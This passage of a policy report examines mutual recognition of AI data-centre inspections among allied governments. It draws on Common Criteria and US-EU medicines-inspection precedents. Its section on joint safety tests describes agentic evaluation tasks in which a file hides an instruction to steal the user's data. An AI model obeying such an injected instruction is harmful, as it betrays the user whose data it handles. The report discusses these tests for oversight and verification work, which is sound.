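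Inspectors can also account for all the computing time. A hall with 30,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer declares 15 million for training, the bank and the insurer use 4 million, and maintenance takes 1 million, then 1.6 million are unexplained. The chips may have been idle for those hours, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training, they could have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. One such month would provide less than a quarter of that, but five would exceed it. Whether a 7 percent gap is acceptable therefore depends on how long it lasts and what the governments are trying to rule out.

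Power use and network traffic can also indicate whether a cluster is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested what happens when a customer disguises its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording raw evidence at the data center's connection to the outside world, which avoids putting a device on every chip. Someone would still have to work out whether that evidence matched the declared run.

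Inspectors can more easily show that some chips *cannot* take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and only a very slow connection to anything else. Such a group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train across many groups. They think this is probably possible with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. The arrangement might suit the Japanese bank's part of the hall, since the bank runs finished models. It would not help with the British developer, which is there to train models.

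Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That would involve special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate facility, checked by both sides, to analyze the results. For now, Norwegian inspectors could compare the developer's logs with the billing records and the electricity meter. Japanese inspectors would probably reach the same finding, mainly because they would be reading the same logs.

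### Safety controls on the models

The last object of inspection is the set of controls meant to stop a model from doing harm: filters that block dangerous requests, systems that look for misuse, limits on what an AI agent may do without permission, and the model's training to refuse. Inspectors can confirm that a filter is switched on or that a log exists, but they have to test the model to find out whether the controls work.

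Evaluators can run such tests from anywhere, so visiting the building adds little, though a visit can help show that the model they tested is the one customers use. Nvidia and other chip designers offer a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to let outsiders run an agreed test on a model without being able to copy it. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried this with the developer Anthropic, but they expect that determined attackers could defeat current versions of the feature. A new version of the model or its filters can also make an earlier test out of date.

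The best available evidence on whether two governments' evaluators would agree comes from joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain, Japan and Canada belong to it but Norway does not, so Norway, the inspecting country in the hypothetical case, would have the least shared experience in testing.

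### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. The first, a pilot in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 model. *A pilot testing exercise* describes how members ran the tests on two software platforms, documented their methods and discussed how the differences affected the results. The second, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

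The third test covered AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on it in full. One part dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran two models through tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools so that harmful actions would have no real effect. Two other models marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people from the participating institutes then marked the attempts too.

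The models did badly, with a pass rate of about 40 percent in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. More important for recognition, the two judge models disagreed with the human markers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. These figures do not measure how often institutes disagreed with each other, but if Norway used a judge model and Japan used people, their results could differ on roughly a quarter of the tasks.

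The marking rules also matter, because two governments can agree about what a model did and still reach different verdicts. In some of the exercise's tasks, a user asked for something harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data. A model that refused the whole task failed under the exercise's rules because it had not done the harmless part. A government that cares only about preventing theft might count the same refusal as a pass.

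The other part of the third test concerned hacking skills. Evaluators from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two openly available models on existing sets of cybersecurity problems. They all began with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Each institute then changed different settings. One model became less accurate at higher temperatures, while the other was largely unaffected. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. The models also ran into software faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so some of the scores may be too low. The exercise was small, and UK AISI notes its narrow choice of models and limited statistical power.

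These results suggest that two institutes might disagree because they choose different settings, use different software, score by different rules, or miss a fault in the test environment. UK AISI reports that the two earlier exercises had already shown that small changes in method can greatly change the outcome. But the network appears not to have published how often two institutes reach the same verdict when they test the same model separately, which is the figure a recognizing state would most like to see.

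The third exercise could hardly have produced that figure, because the members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. Australia, Japan and South Korea did check Singapore's marking of the English answers, which comes close to a second opinion on one step. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya helped to design tasks in the third exercise, but the paper found no record that it ran a model in any of the three. An institute that has only translated or marked answers has not yet shown that it can repeat a partner's test, so it may struggle to judge whether the partner did it well.

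Since then, the network has begun to write down common methods. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria when they compare models, but allows different prompts and settings when the goal is to measure the most a model can do. It leaves out the parts that an inspection of safety controls would need most: attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will work on further common practices, especially for agents.

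### Candidate standards

Inspectors also need a standard, and no published one covers all five objects. The candidates mostly concern security and differ in how much they leave to the inspector's judgment.

**General information-security standards**, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, are the most familiar. Under ISO 27001, a company decides which part of its business the certificate will cover, assesses its own risks, and selects measures to address them. It must justify leaving out any of the 93 measures in the standard's annex. An auditor checks that the company has a sensible process and follows it. Accreditation bodies already accept each other's work on these certificates under an international arrangement, which makes ISO 27001 attractive for recognition. But two data centers can hold the same certificate with very different defenses, since each company's management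 decides how much risk to accept. The auditor must judge whether the measures suit the risks, and a typical auditor has little experience with attackers who want a frontier model.

The US government's catalog of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, is more detailed but leaves many values for each organization to set. One control, for example, requires a limit on consecutive failed login attempts but doesn't specify the limit. If the four governments adopted this catalog, they would have to agree on these values. Otherwise Norway could certify a site that allows twenty attempts, and Canada, expecting a limit of three, would learn of the difference only later.

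**RAND's security levels** start from the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND describe five levels of protection:

| Level | A system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the world's leading state hackers |
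| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, proposes security measures for each level, based on the attackers that level should withstand. For level 3, these are about ten experienced people with a budget of up to $1 million, and for level 5, about a thousand people with up to $1 billion. The report judged that no organization could yet reach level 5.

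Several groups have used the levels since then. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework refers to them when recommending how well to protect models with particular capabilities. The SL5 Task Force has been drafting requirements for level 5. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI named level 3 as a minimum, but the final version of July 2025 instead has developers state which attackers they intend to withstand.

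RAND's levels would give allies a shared goal, which ISO 27001 does not. Japan could tell Norway that it wants level 3 at any site that holds frontier weights, and both would know roughly what that means. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a site's measures would stop the attackers that level 3 is meant to stop. They can't observe this directly, and an operator might carry out every recommended measure badly. Two teams are more likely to agree on which measures are present than on which level those measures achieve. To recognize each other's inspections, governments would need to turn the chosen level into specific tests with pass marks.

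**AI Assurance Levels** describe how thoroughly somebody has examined a company's protection, whereas RAND levels describe how strong that protection is. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent private auditors with access to confidential information examine frontier AI companies, and they grade these audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

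Certificates would be clearer if they gave both the RAND security level and the AAL, which grades how thorough the audit was. "RAND level 3, examined at AAL-1" means that the auditor relied mostly on the company's description of its defenses, while at AAL-2 the auditor would have checked more of them. A Japanese official who saw only "level 3" could not tell which kind of audit the company had passed.

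The assurance levels would need some adaptation, because Brundage and colleagues wrote them for audits of developers, and the Norwegian operator only rents out machines. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose methods and change the scope as problems emerge. This helps auditors find unexpected weaknesses, but makes two teams less likely to examine the same things. An agreement could require a fixed set of checks that every team performs in the same way, and let inspectors investigate further as they see fit. Partners would recognize the results of the fixed checks and treat any other findings as useful information.

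### Which objects are ready

The table ranks the five objects of inspection by how ready they are for recognition among allies. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above, and the middle places are close. Security ranks above customers because it already has written standards, while governments still keep their own lists of unacceptable customers. Safety controls rank above the work done because institutes can at least run tests today.

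| Object | Evidence available now | Visit or monitoring | Would a second team agree? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number and location of chips | Inventory, random serial-number checks, power use | A visit for the count; monitoring to detect later removals | Yes, with an agreed sample size | An official list of chips; design checks during construction |
| 2. Security around the weights | Passes, locks, network settings, interviews, penetration tests | A visit for the building; monitoring for software and permissions | Usually on specific facts, less often on the overall level | Specific tests for a chosen RAND level; access to the tenant's side |
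| 3. Who uses the computers | Contracts, ownership records, billing data | Mostly records, with regular updates | Yes on direct customers, less often on hidden owners | A common reporting format; each government keeps its own verdict |
| 4. Safety controls on models | Settings, logs, tests of the model | Repeated tests after updates; a visit adds little | Uncertain, because results depend on settings and marking rules | Common methods for testing safeguards and agents; separate tests of the same model |
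| 5. What work the computers do | Tenant's logs, billing totals, power use, interviews | Continuous monitoring | Yes on what the logs contain, but not on whether they are true | Monitoring hardware and trusted computers for repeating work, probably several years away |

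## Limiting what is recognized: the Common Criteria arrangement

Allies such as Norway and Japan could recognize each other's chip counts today, but not each other's checks on what the chips compute, so their agreement must limit what it covers. Governments had to set such a limit for security evaluations of computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, and they lowered it in 2014.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products like smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates, as Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) reported. Their agreement is now called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Norway joined in May 2000, according to NSA's *Membership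 in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000), and Japan joined later. Common Criteria's *News and Events* gives the number of members as 36 as of August 2025.

### From a company's claims to a certificate abroad

Suppose a Japanese company makes a network switch, a device that passes data between the machines in a data center, and wants to sell it to the Canadian government.

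The company first writes a *security target*, which identifies the exact version of the switch and lists the company's claims about it, for example that only authorized administrators can change its settings. It also states the conditions the claims depend on, such as keeping the switch in a locked room. Evaluators then check whether the claims are justified. A switch could pass and still have a weak feature that the company left out of its security target.

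A *protection profile* limits this freedom. It is a set of requirements written in advance for one type of product, and a company that claims conformance must meet all of them. The profile for network devices comes with a mandatory supporting document from ND iTC, an international group of government agencies, companies and laboratories. The document explains what evaluators test and how deeply, so that different laboratories get comparable results.

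The company then hires a laboratory. The laboratory needs accreditation for its general competence and usually a license from the national certification body for its competence in security evaluation. The laboratory studies the company's documents, tests the switch and sends a technical report to the certification body, which in Japan is a government agency, IPA. The certification body monitors the laboratory's work, checks that the conclusions follow from the evidence, and issues a certificate with a public summary.

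Canada has accepted IPA's verdict, so it can now buy the switch without evaluating it again. However, the certificate has no legal effect in Canada. According to CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), the members' commitments are not legally binding, and a certificate is not a warranty.

### The seven assurance levels

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a standard package of things that evaluators must examine. NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* defines it as a point on a predefined scale. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product does what its documentation describes. At EAL2, they also see design information and the developer's own test results. At EAL4, they study source code and check the security of the site where the developer builds the product. EAL7 requires a mathematical proof about the design.

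| Level | Official name | Recognized from 2000 | Recognized since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Yes | Yes |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Yes | Yes |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Yes | Only through a joint profile |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Yes | Only through a joint profile |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | No | No |
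| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | No | No |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | No | No |

Like the AI Assurance Levels, EALs grade how thoroughly a product was examined, not how secure it is. A switch with modest security claims can reach EAL4, while a much better protected one stops at EAL2 because its maker didn't want to pay for a more thorough evaluation.

### Why members lowered the ceiling

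The 2000 arrangement covered EAL1 through EAL4. Its preamble states that even the most carefully written criteria can't cover every case, so evaluators need expert judgment. Members planned to build trust in each other's judgment. This trust matters more at EAL4, where evaluators have to interpret a design and its code, than at EAL1.

In September 2012 the members' management committee met in Paris and agreed that government agencies, companies and laboratories from several countries would jointly write *collaborative protection profiles*, and that recognition without such a profile would stop at EAL2. The revised arrangement took effect on September 8, 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity authority, BSI, says the arrangement covers certificates based on a collaborative profile, and other certificates only up to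 EAL2, plus checks on how the developer fixes reported flaws. A collaborative profile may include requirements up to EAL4. Older certificates kept their recognition, and evaluations already under way could finish under the old rules until September 2017.

The CCRA's *Vision Statement* gives two reasons for limiting recognition. Members wanted to raise the general security of ordinary commercial products without greatly increasing their price or delaying their release. They also wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, which required more standardization.

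Distrust may have been another reason. Gerald Krummeck, who ran the German laboratory of the evaluation company atsec, wrote in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some nations apparently no longer trusted others' certificates at the levels they used to accept. He was guessing at the committee's motives, and his company sold the deeper evaluations that would lose recognition. But his account fits what the committee did, since governments that trusted each other's EAL4 work would have had little reason to stop recognizing it.

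CCRA (2012) records that all members supported joint profiles but two objected to the EAL2 limit. Any change to the arrangement needed unanimous consent, so the two must eventually have accepted the limit.

Krummeck's main objection was that a checklist can't replace an expert. He didn't mind a doctor using a checklist, but he would leave a doctor who could diagnose only the diseases on it. One reader replied that laboratories could make their work repeatable by documenting each test well enough for another laboratory to run it again. Another pointed out that the new approach still left room for judgment in the search for vulnerabilities, where judgment is most useful. The replies support the same mix of fixed checks and free investigation that would suit data centers, provided that evaluators write down what they did.

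Joint profiles also took a long time to write. atsec (2013) complained that a year after the Paris meeting, none of the 119 profiles on the Common Criteria website was a joint one. Several have appeared since, for products including network devices, disk encryption, databases and printers. Governments needed more than three and a half years to agree on how to test databases, from the first requirements put out for review in October 2016 to the finished profile in June 2020. They needed about as long for dedicated security components, such as chips that store keys, from December 2016 to September 2020.

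### How members check one another

The CCRA divides its members into certificate-authorizing participants, which issue certificates, and certificate-consuming participants, which only accept them. Consuming members don't need an evaluation program of their own, but a country that wants to issue certificates must show that it can do the work. Experts from existing members watch its certification body handle real cases, a process called *shadow certification*. They must review at least two cases and discuss them on site, according to *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC. All existing members must then agree to admit the country as an issuer.

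After that, members assess each issuer at least every five years. These checks are called voluntary periodic assessments and, like everything else in the arrangement, are not legally binding. If two members cannot settle a disagreement, one of them may stop recognizing the affected certificates.

Members can also stop issuing certificates and still accept those issued by others. Britain, a founding member, did this in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said there was little demand for certification in Britain and evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security. New Zealand followed in 2021. Only 18 members were issuing certificates in March 2023. Members of a data-center agreement would probably divide the same way, since few governments will train a team for a handful of sites. But if Norway were the only one with inspectors, nobody else would be qualified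 to shadow them, so at least two of the four governments should be able to inspect.

The arrangement has a narrow exception for national security. A member may refuse a certificate when it wants to use the product to protect information classified under its own law, but only for that use. Canada could therefore reject the Japanese switch for a military network and still have to accept it for the tax office. The wording of such an exception would matter more for data centers, because national security is the main reason to inspect them. If Japan could refuse a Norwegian inspection whenever it saw a security concern, its promise to recognize inspections would not bind it. Limiting refusals to halls that held Japan's classified data would still oblige it to accept the inspection for the bank.

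### Deeper recognition in Europe

European governments went further in a smaller group, SOG-IS. According to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, France, Germany and Britain, later joined by the Netherlands, recognized each other's certificates up to EAL7. A wider agreement with eight initial signatories, including Norway, replaced this one in April 2010. It covered all products up to EAL4, and higher levels only in certain technical domains. Examples of these domains are smart cards and similar chips, and devices in a protective casing (Viou 2026).

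SOG-IS could recognize more because it limited the deepest recognition to a few products and a few experienced certification bodies. Those bodies also wrote detailed common guidance on how to attack a smart card and rate the attack's difficulty. A French team and a German team that follow this guidance on the same kind of chip have much less to disagree about than two teams evaluating any kind of product.

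SOG-IS also provides the closest precedent in this field for inspecting a building. At higher assurance levels, evaluators visit the sites where a company designs and makes its chips. One factory may make chips for dozens of products, so the major certification bodies accepted a single site audit instead of each sending auditors. TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* reports that this practice will continue under the EU's new scheme. TrustCB sells site certifications, so it has an interest in the practice continuing. The arrangement covers only part of what a data-center inspection would examine, but it shows that certifiers in several countries can use the same record of guards, doors and procedures.

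France and Germany have a separate agreement covering their fixed-time schemes, which give a laboratory a set number of working days to study a product and try to break it. ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement* commits the two countries to keep their levels of assurance comparable. A fixed time limit would also make penetration tests of data centers easier to compare.

### Where the EU scheme stands in 2026

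The EU is replacing SOG-IS with its own scheme, EUCC, which opened in February 2025. Personal notes by k-candidate (2025) summarize its rules. EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ in how skilled an attacker the evaluators imitate. Certificates last up to five years, and the bodies that issue "high" certificates review each other every five years. Thales' *Introducing EUCC* reports that France issued the first two certificates about six weeks after the scheme opened, one for a Thales smart card used in tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours.

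National schemes in the EU had to stop issuing their own new certificates after February 27, 2026. EUCC is now in regular use, and *Documents*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes certificates from April 2026. Evaluators are still moving to the newest version of the standard. They may use profiles written for the older version until the end of 2027 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has also proposed a revised certification framework, so the rules may change again.

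EUCC also nearly separated the EU from the other CCRA members. The scheme lets private companies issue certificates, whereas the CCRA requires a government body to issue or supervise them. Eurosmart (2023), an association of the digital security industry, warned that companies could lose international recognition. In March 2025 the CCRA's management committee adopted a solution. A private certifier needs a license from the national authority, and the authority must review each certificate before it can carry the CCRA mark. If the Swedish authority finds a problem, the certificate remains valid in the EU, but other CCRA members don't have to recognize it.

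The same thing could happen to a data-center agreement. Norway is not in the EU but adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area. If the EU created its own certificate for AI data centers, Norway might have to use it, and Britain, Japan and Canada would then need to decide whether to accept it.

### Testing the criticisms

**Laboratories compete for clients.** The company that wants the certificate usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Companies can also choose among countries. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the atsec group has done more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes. The main safeguard is the certification body, which follows each evaluation and can withdraw a laboratory's license. But atsec argued in 2013 that the arrangement didn't properly specify how members should supervise their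 laboratories. None of this proves that laboratories go easy on their clients.

EUCC may extend the problem to the certifiers. atsec's *Our first EUCC certificate* describes a data-erasure program, Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1, that an atsec laboratory evaluated at EAL2 and an atsec certification body certified. EU rules require certifiers to be impartial, but a foreign government would reasonably want someone outside the company to check. Data-center inspections can easily avoid the problem, because the Norwegian inspectorate can charge the operator a fee and choose the team itself.

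**Evaluators study paperwork instead of the product.** Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported critics' complaint that the process focuses on how a company developed a product, not how well it works. A manager at the security company Symantec said a profile gave customers no assurance about vulnerabilities in the software. The criticism is fairer at low levels than at high ones, where evaluators spend much more time trying to break the product. But deep evaluations also miss flaws. In 2017 researchers found that security chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Some of the chips had certificates above EAL4, so anyone who had relied on the evaluation missed the flaw too. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

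**Evaluations are slow.** GovLoop's *Common Criteria*, an old post on a website for government employees, puts a typical EAL4 certification at 12 to 18 months and notes that some computer parts are on sale for less time than that. NIAP (2023), the US certification scheme, says that its profile-based evaluations give buyers faster access to products. A blog post and a scheme's own brochure are not enough to establish how much time the change saved, but the delay was clearly part of the reason governments gave up recognition of deeper evaluations.

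The criticism that certificates describe outdated versions is largely correct. The old UK ITSEC Scheme's *Certified Product List* told users that a certificate reflected the certifier's view on the day of issue and gave no assurance about patches downloaded later. If a developer releases a patch every month, it will release 60 during the life of a five-year certificate. A security-conscious customer would install them all and would then be using a product that nobody had evaluated. Since June 2019, the CCRA has moved certificates to an archive after five years. Developers can also report changes to the certification body, which extends the certificate if the changes are minor and requires a new evaluation if they are major.

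Despite these criticisms, recognition does spare governments some work. Fifty-two of atsec's evaluations under the three European schemes put products on the US government's approved list, so US laboratories didn't have to repeat the evaluations. Britain's decision to stop issuing certificates supports the criticisms, though Britain still accepts certificates from other countries.

### What to recognize first at a data center

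The CCRA began with fairly deep recognition, then had to reduce it. Norway, Britain, Japan and Canada could start low and avoid taking back something they had already promised. They would first recognize a short list of checks that any competent team can repeat:

- the count of a random sample of chips
- the comparison of working passes with the list of current employees
- the speed limit on outgoing connections from the machines that store model weights

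Each government would still judge for itself whether the site as a whole was secure enough. To recognize each other's penetration tests and overall verdicts, the governments would first have to write a site profile, the equivalent of a joint protection profile, with exact tests and pass marks for a chosen level of security. Experience with databases and security components suggests that writing the profile could take nearly four years. Four governments writing about one kind of building may be faster, especially if they adapt existing security standards.

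A low ceiling limits how much inspection time recognition can save. Suppose a full inspection takes 20 working days, 4 of them for the simple checks. If Britain, Japan and Canada each inspected the Norwegian site in full, they would spend 60 days in total, and recognizing Norway's simple checks would save only 12. Most of the potential savings depend on the site profile. Until it is ready, the three governments could use Norway's other findings as evidence, which might let them shorten their own visits.

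Allied governments could also follow SOG-IS and recognize more thorough inspections in one narrow area. The room and machines that hold the weights are a good candidate because they are a small part of the site but the most important. Two governments with experienced inspectors could agree on this first and let others join later.

### When a finding expires

Anyone can tell whether a certificate applies to a network switch by checking its version number. A data center has no version number, and its operator replaces chips, updates software and changes access passes every week, while new tenants move in.

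One way to set an expiry date is to estimate how quickly a finding becomes false. If the chance that a finding becomes false in any week is *p*, the chance that it still holds after *n* weeks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 2 percent for the finding that no former employee has a working pass, and 0.1 percent for the finding that the walls and doors match the plans. After a year, the first has a 35 percent chance of still being true and the second 95 percent. If Japan wants that chance to be at least 90 percent, it should trust the first for about five weeks and the second for about two years. The weekly percentages are invented, but Norwegian inspectors could estimate real ones from the operator's records and from what they find on repeat visits.

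Each finding should have its own expiry date, because a single date for the whole certificate, like the five years in Common Criteria, would be far too long for findings about access passes or needlessly short for findings about walls. The inspectorate could renew the short-lived findings remotely, for example by comparing the list of pass holders with the payroll every month.

A finding should end before its expiry date if a change could make something the inspectors recorded untrue. The table applies this test to the Norwegian site, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

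| Change | Findings it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patches, new staff, replacement of failed chips | None, if the operator follows the procedures that inspectors examined | The operator keeps a log, and inspectors sample it at the next visit |
| A new tenant in a separate part of the hall | The list of customers | The operator reports it within a week |
| A new tenant on a network connected to the weights | The separation between tenants | Inspectors test the separation before the tenant starts |
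| A new guard company or pass system | Who can enter | Inspectors repeat those checks within 30 days |
| A new outgoing connection from machines that store weights | The limit on how fast data can leave | Inspectors measure the limit before the operator uses the connection |
| A change of more than 10 percent in the number of chips since the last count | The chip count and the expected power use | Inspectors count again |
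| A new hall, a new owner or a successful break-in | Most of them | Inspectors carry out a full inspection, and recognition of the affected findings pauses until they finish |

Routine changes must not trigger a visit. If 5 percent of 30,000 chips fail each year, the operator replaces about 29 a week, and inspecting after each replacement would require near-constant visits. But an operator that added 100 chips a week would add 5,200 in a year, an increase of 17 percent. The limit that triggers a visit should therefore count all changes since the last inspection.

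The operator shouldn't decide alone which changes are minor, because it has an interest in avoiding visits. It could describe each change and propose a category, as developers do under Common Criteria. The Norwegian inspectorate would confirm or correct the category, then tell the British, Japanese and Canadian governments which findings no longer held.

A finding can also lapse when nothing at the site has changed. If researchers discover how to bypass the model of lock used on the server hall doors, the record that the doors were locked is still accurate, but it is no longer evidence that they keep intruders out. The inspectorate would need to follow news of such weaknesses and know which sites have the affected equipment, so its reports should list the make and version of every lock, camera and network device that a finding depends on.

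## Judging whether a partner's inspectors can be trusted: medicines factories

If Japan accepts Norway's record that every door to the server hall was locked, it is relying on the inspectors who checked them, so it needs a way to judge in advance whether those inspectors are competent and honest. The United States and the European Union faced the same problem with medicine factories. In 1998 they agreed to recognize each other's inspections, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not finish assessing the EU's inspectorates until 2019 for human medicines and 2026 for veterinary medicines.

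### What inspectors look for in a medicine factory

Regulators can't establish that a medicine is safe by testing alone, because many tests destroy the pill and a sample can miss a bad batch. They therefore also require good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers how a factory obtains its ingredients, runs its equipment, tests its products and investigates mistakes. Much of the evidence of compliance is on paper. In a sample of the faults that inspectors cited in fiscal year 2019, 58 percent concerned records, laboratory controls or equipment, according to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2020).

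The FDA carries out several kinds of inspection. A *routine surveillance inspection* shows whether a factory generally follows GMP. A *pre-approval inspection* shows whether it can make a particular new medicine as the company's application describes. A *for-cause inspection* follows a complaint or another sign of trouble.

Inspections of medicines factories resemble data-center inspections more closely than Common Criteria evaluations do, because inspectors examine a working site instead of a fixed version of a product. Two good teams may record different things. FDA's question-and-answer document *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes every inspection as a snapshot whose observations may or may not overlap with those of the next inspection.

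### Why the first agreement stalled

The 1998 agreement gave the FDA three years to decide whether the inspection systems of the 15 EU member states were equivalent to its own. To count as equivalent under the agreement's *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, the systems only had to be similar enough for each side to get adequate information from the other's reports. The annex expressly did not require identical procedures.

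The FDA still had to decide how similar a partner's inspection system had to be to its own. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists about 30 criteria that both sides had accepted, including legal power to inspect factories and copy documents, trained staff, rules against conflicts of interest, and the ability to take bad products off the market. Eight months into the three-year transition period, the FDA had not settled how to apply these criteria or identified which features of its own system a partner needed to share. Its teams would work that out as they assessed the first countries, and it would withhold all final judgments until the transition ended. GAO thought the FDA needed to explain its method first to be sure of treating countries consistently.

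The work was also expensive. The FDA expected to spend about $10 million and 125 staff-years between 1999 and 2002. The three-year transition alone would take 105 staff-years, or seven for each country, including training and meetings. The agency had already spent an estimated $3 million negotiating the agreement and preparing the US regulation.

According to PharmTech's *EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement GMP inspections*, the two sides disagreed about how much to protect companies' confidential information, and the FDA doubted that every national authority in the EU was competent. Those doubts became critical in 2004, when ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU and the FDA had to judge them too. The annex never fully took effect.

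### The capability assessment, step by step

In September 2014, the EU invited the FDA to observe its existing audits of member states' authorities. This gave the FDA a ready-made way to compare inspectorates, which it had lacked in 1999. The EU's auditors use 78 indicators, drawn mainly from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which more than 50 medicines authorities, including the FDA, develop common standards and inspection procedures.

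For each authority, the assessment went roughly as follows:

1. EU auditors examined the authority against the 78 indicators while FDA officials observed.
2. As part of the audit, they watched the authority's inspectors at work in a medicine factory.
3. The FDA made its own review of the authority's documents. It read the conflict-of-interest policy, the GMP legislation, inspectors' training records, a sample of inspection reports, the list of factories, the program of routine visits and many written procedures.
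4. The FDA decided whether the authority was capable. If it decided against, it had to explain what the authority needed to correct, and the EU could then ask for a reassessment.
5. After recognition, each side continues to audit its own authorities and may invite the other to take part.

*Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) contains the revised annex, which the two sides signed in early 2017. Under it, the EU decides whether the FDA is "equivalent", while the FDA decides whether each European authority is "capable". The legal definition of "capable" is almost circular, because a capable authority is one that the FDA has found capable under the annex's criteria and US law. The FDA's questions and answers are more informative, and list seven requirements that each have a fairly obvious counterpart for data centers.

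| A capable medicines authority | What Japan might ask Norway to show |
|---|---|
| Has legal authority to inspect against a GMP standard | A law that lets inspectors enter without the operator's consent, and a written standard to check against |
| Manages conflicts of interest | Inspectors declare shares and past jobs, and nobody inspects a former employer |
| Evaluates and reduces risks | A method for deciding which sites and which faults come first |
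| Oversees the factories on its territory | A complete register of large data centers, with the date of each visit |
| Has adequate resources and uses them | Money for a full team, its equipment and unplanned visits |
| Employs trained inspectors who can spot dangerous practices | Training records, past reports and results from practice inspections |
| Can act to protect the public | Power to order repairs or to stop the use of a hall |

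The 2017 annex repeats that a capable authority's procedures need not be identical to the FDA's. The two sides respond differently to a bad inspection, for example. A European authority may issue a statement of non-compliance, after which the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU, while the FDA might send a warning letter, which is only advisory.

The two sides can tolerate this difference because the annex defines accepting a document as relying on its factual findings. The FDA reads the European report, classifies the factory itself and chooses its own response. So despite its name, the agreement requires each side to accept only the other's factual findings, which is also all that Japan accepted in the case of the eleven stale passes. It is still more binding than ordinary reliance, because each side needs a specific reason to reject a finding.

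Watching inspectors at work would not have been enough. Suppose Japanese observers attend *n* Norwegian inspections, and the inspectors make a serious mistake on a fraction *m* of their visits. The chance that the observers see no serious mistake is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With two visits, this chance stays above 5 percent until *m* reaches about 78 percent, and with ten, until *m* reaches about 26 percent. Training records, old reports and supervision procedures are worth reviewing too, because they cover far more inspections than observers can attend.

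Allies could also follow the FDA's example and use audits conducted by others. If all four governments had inspectorates and each assessed the other three separately, they would need twelve assessments, compared with four if they audited each inspectorate once with the others observing. Each government could still reach its own decision.

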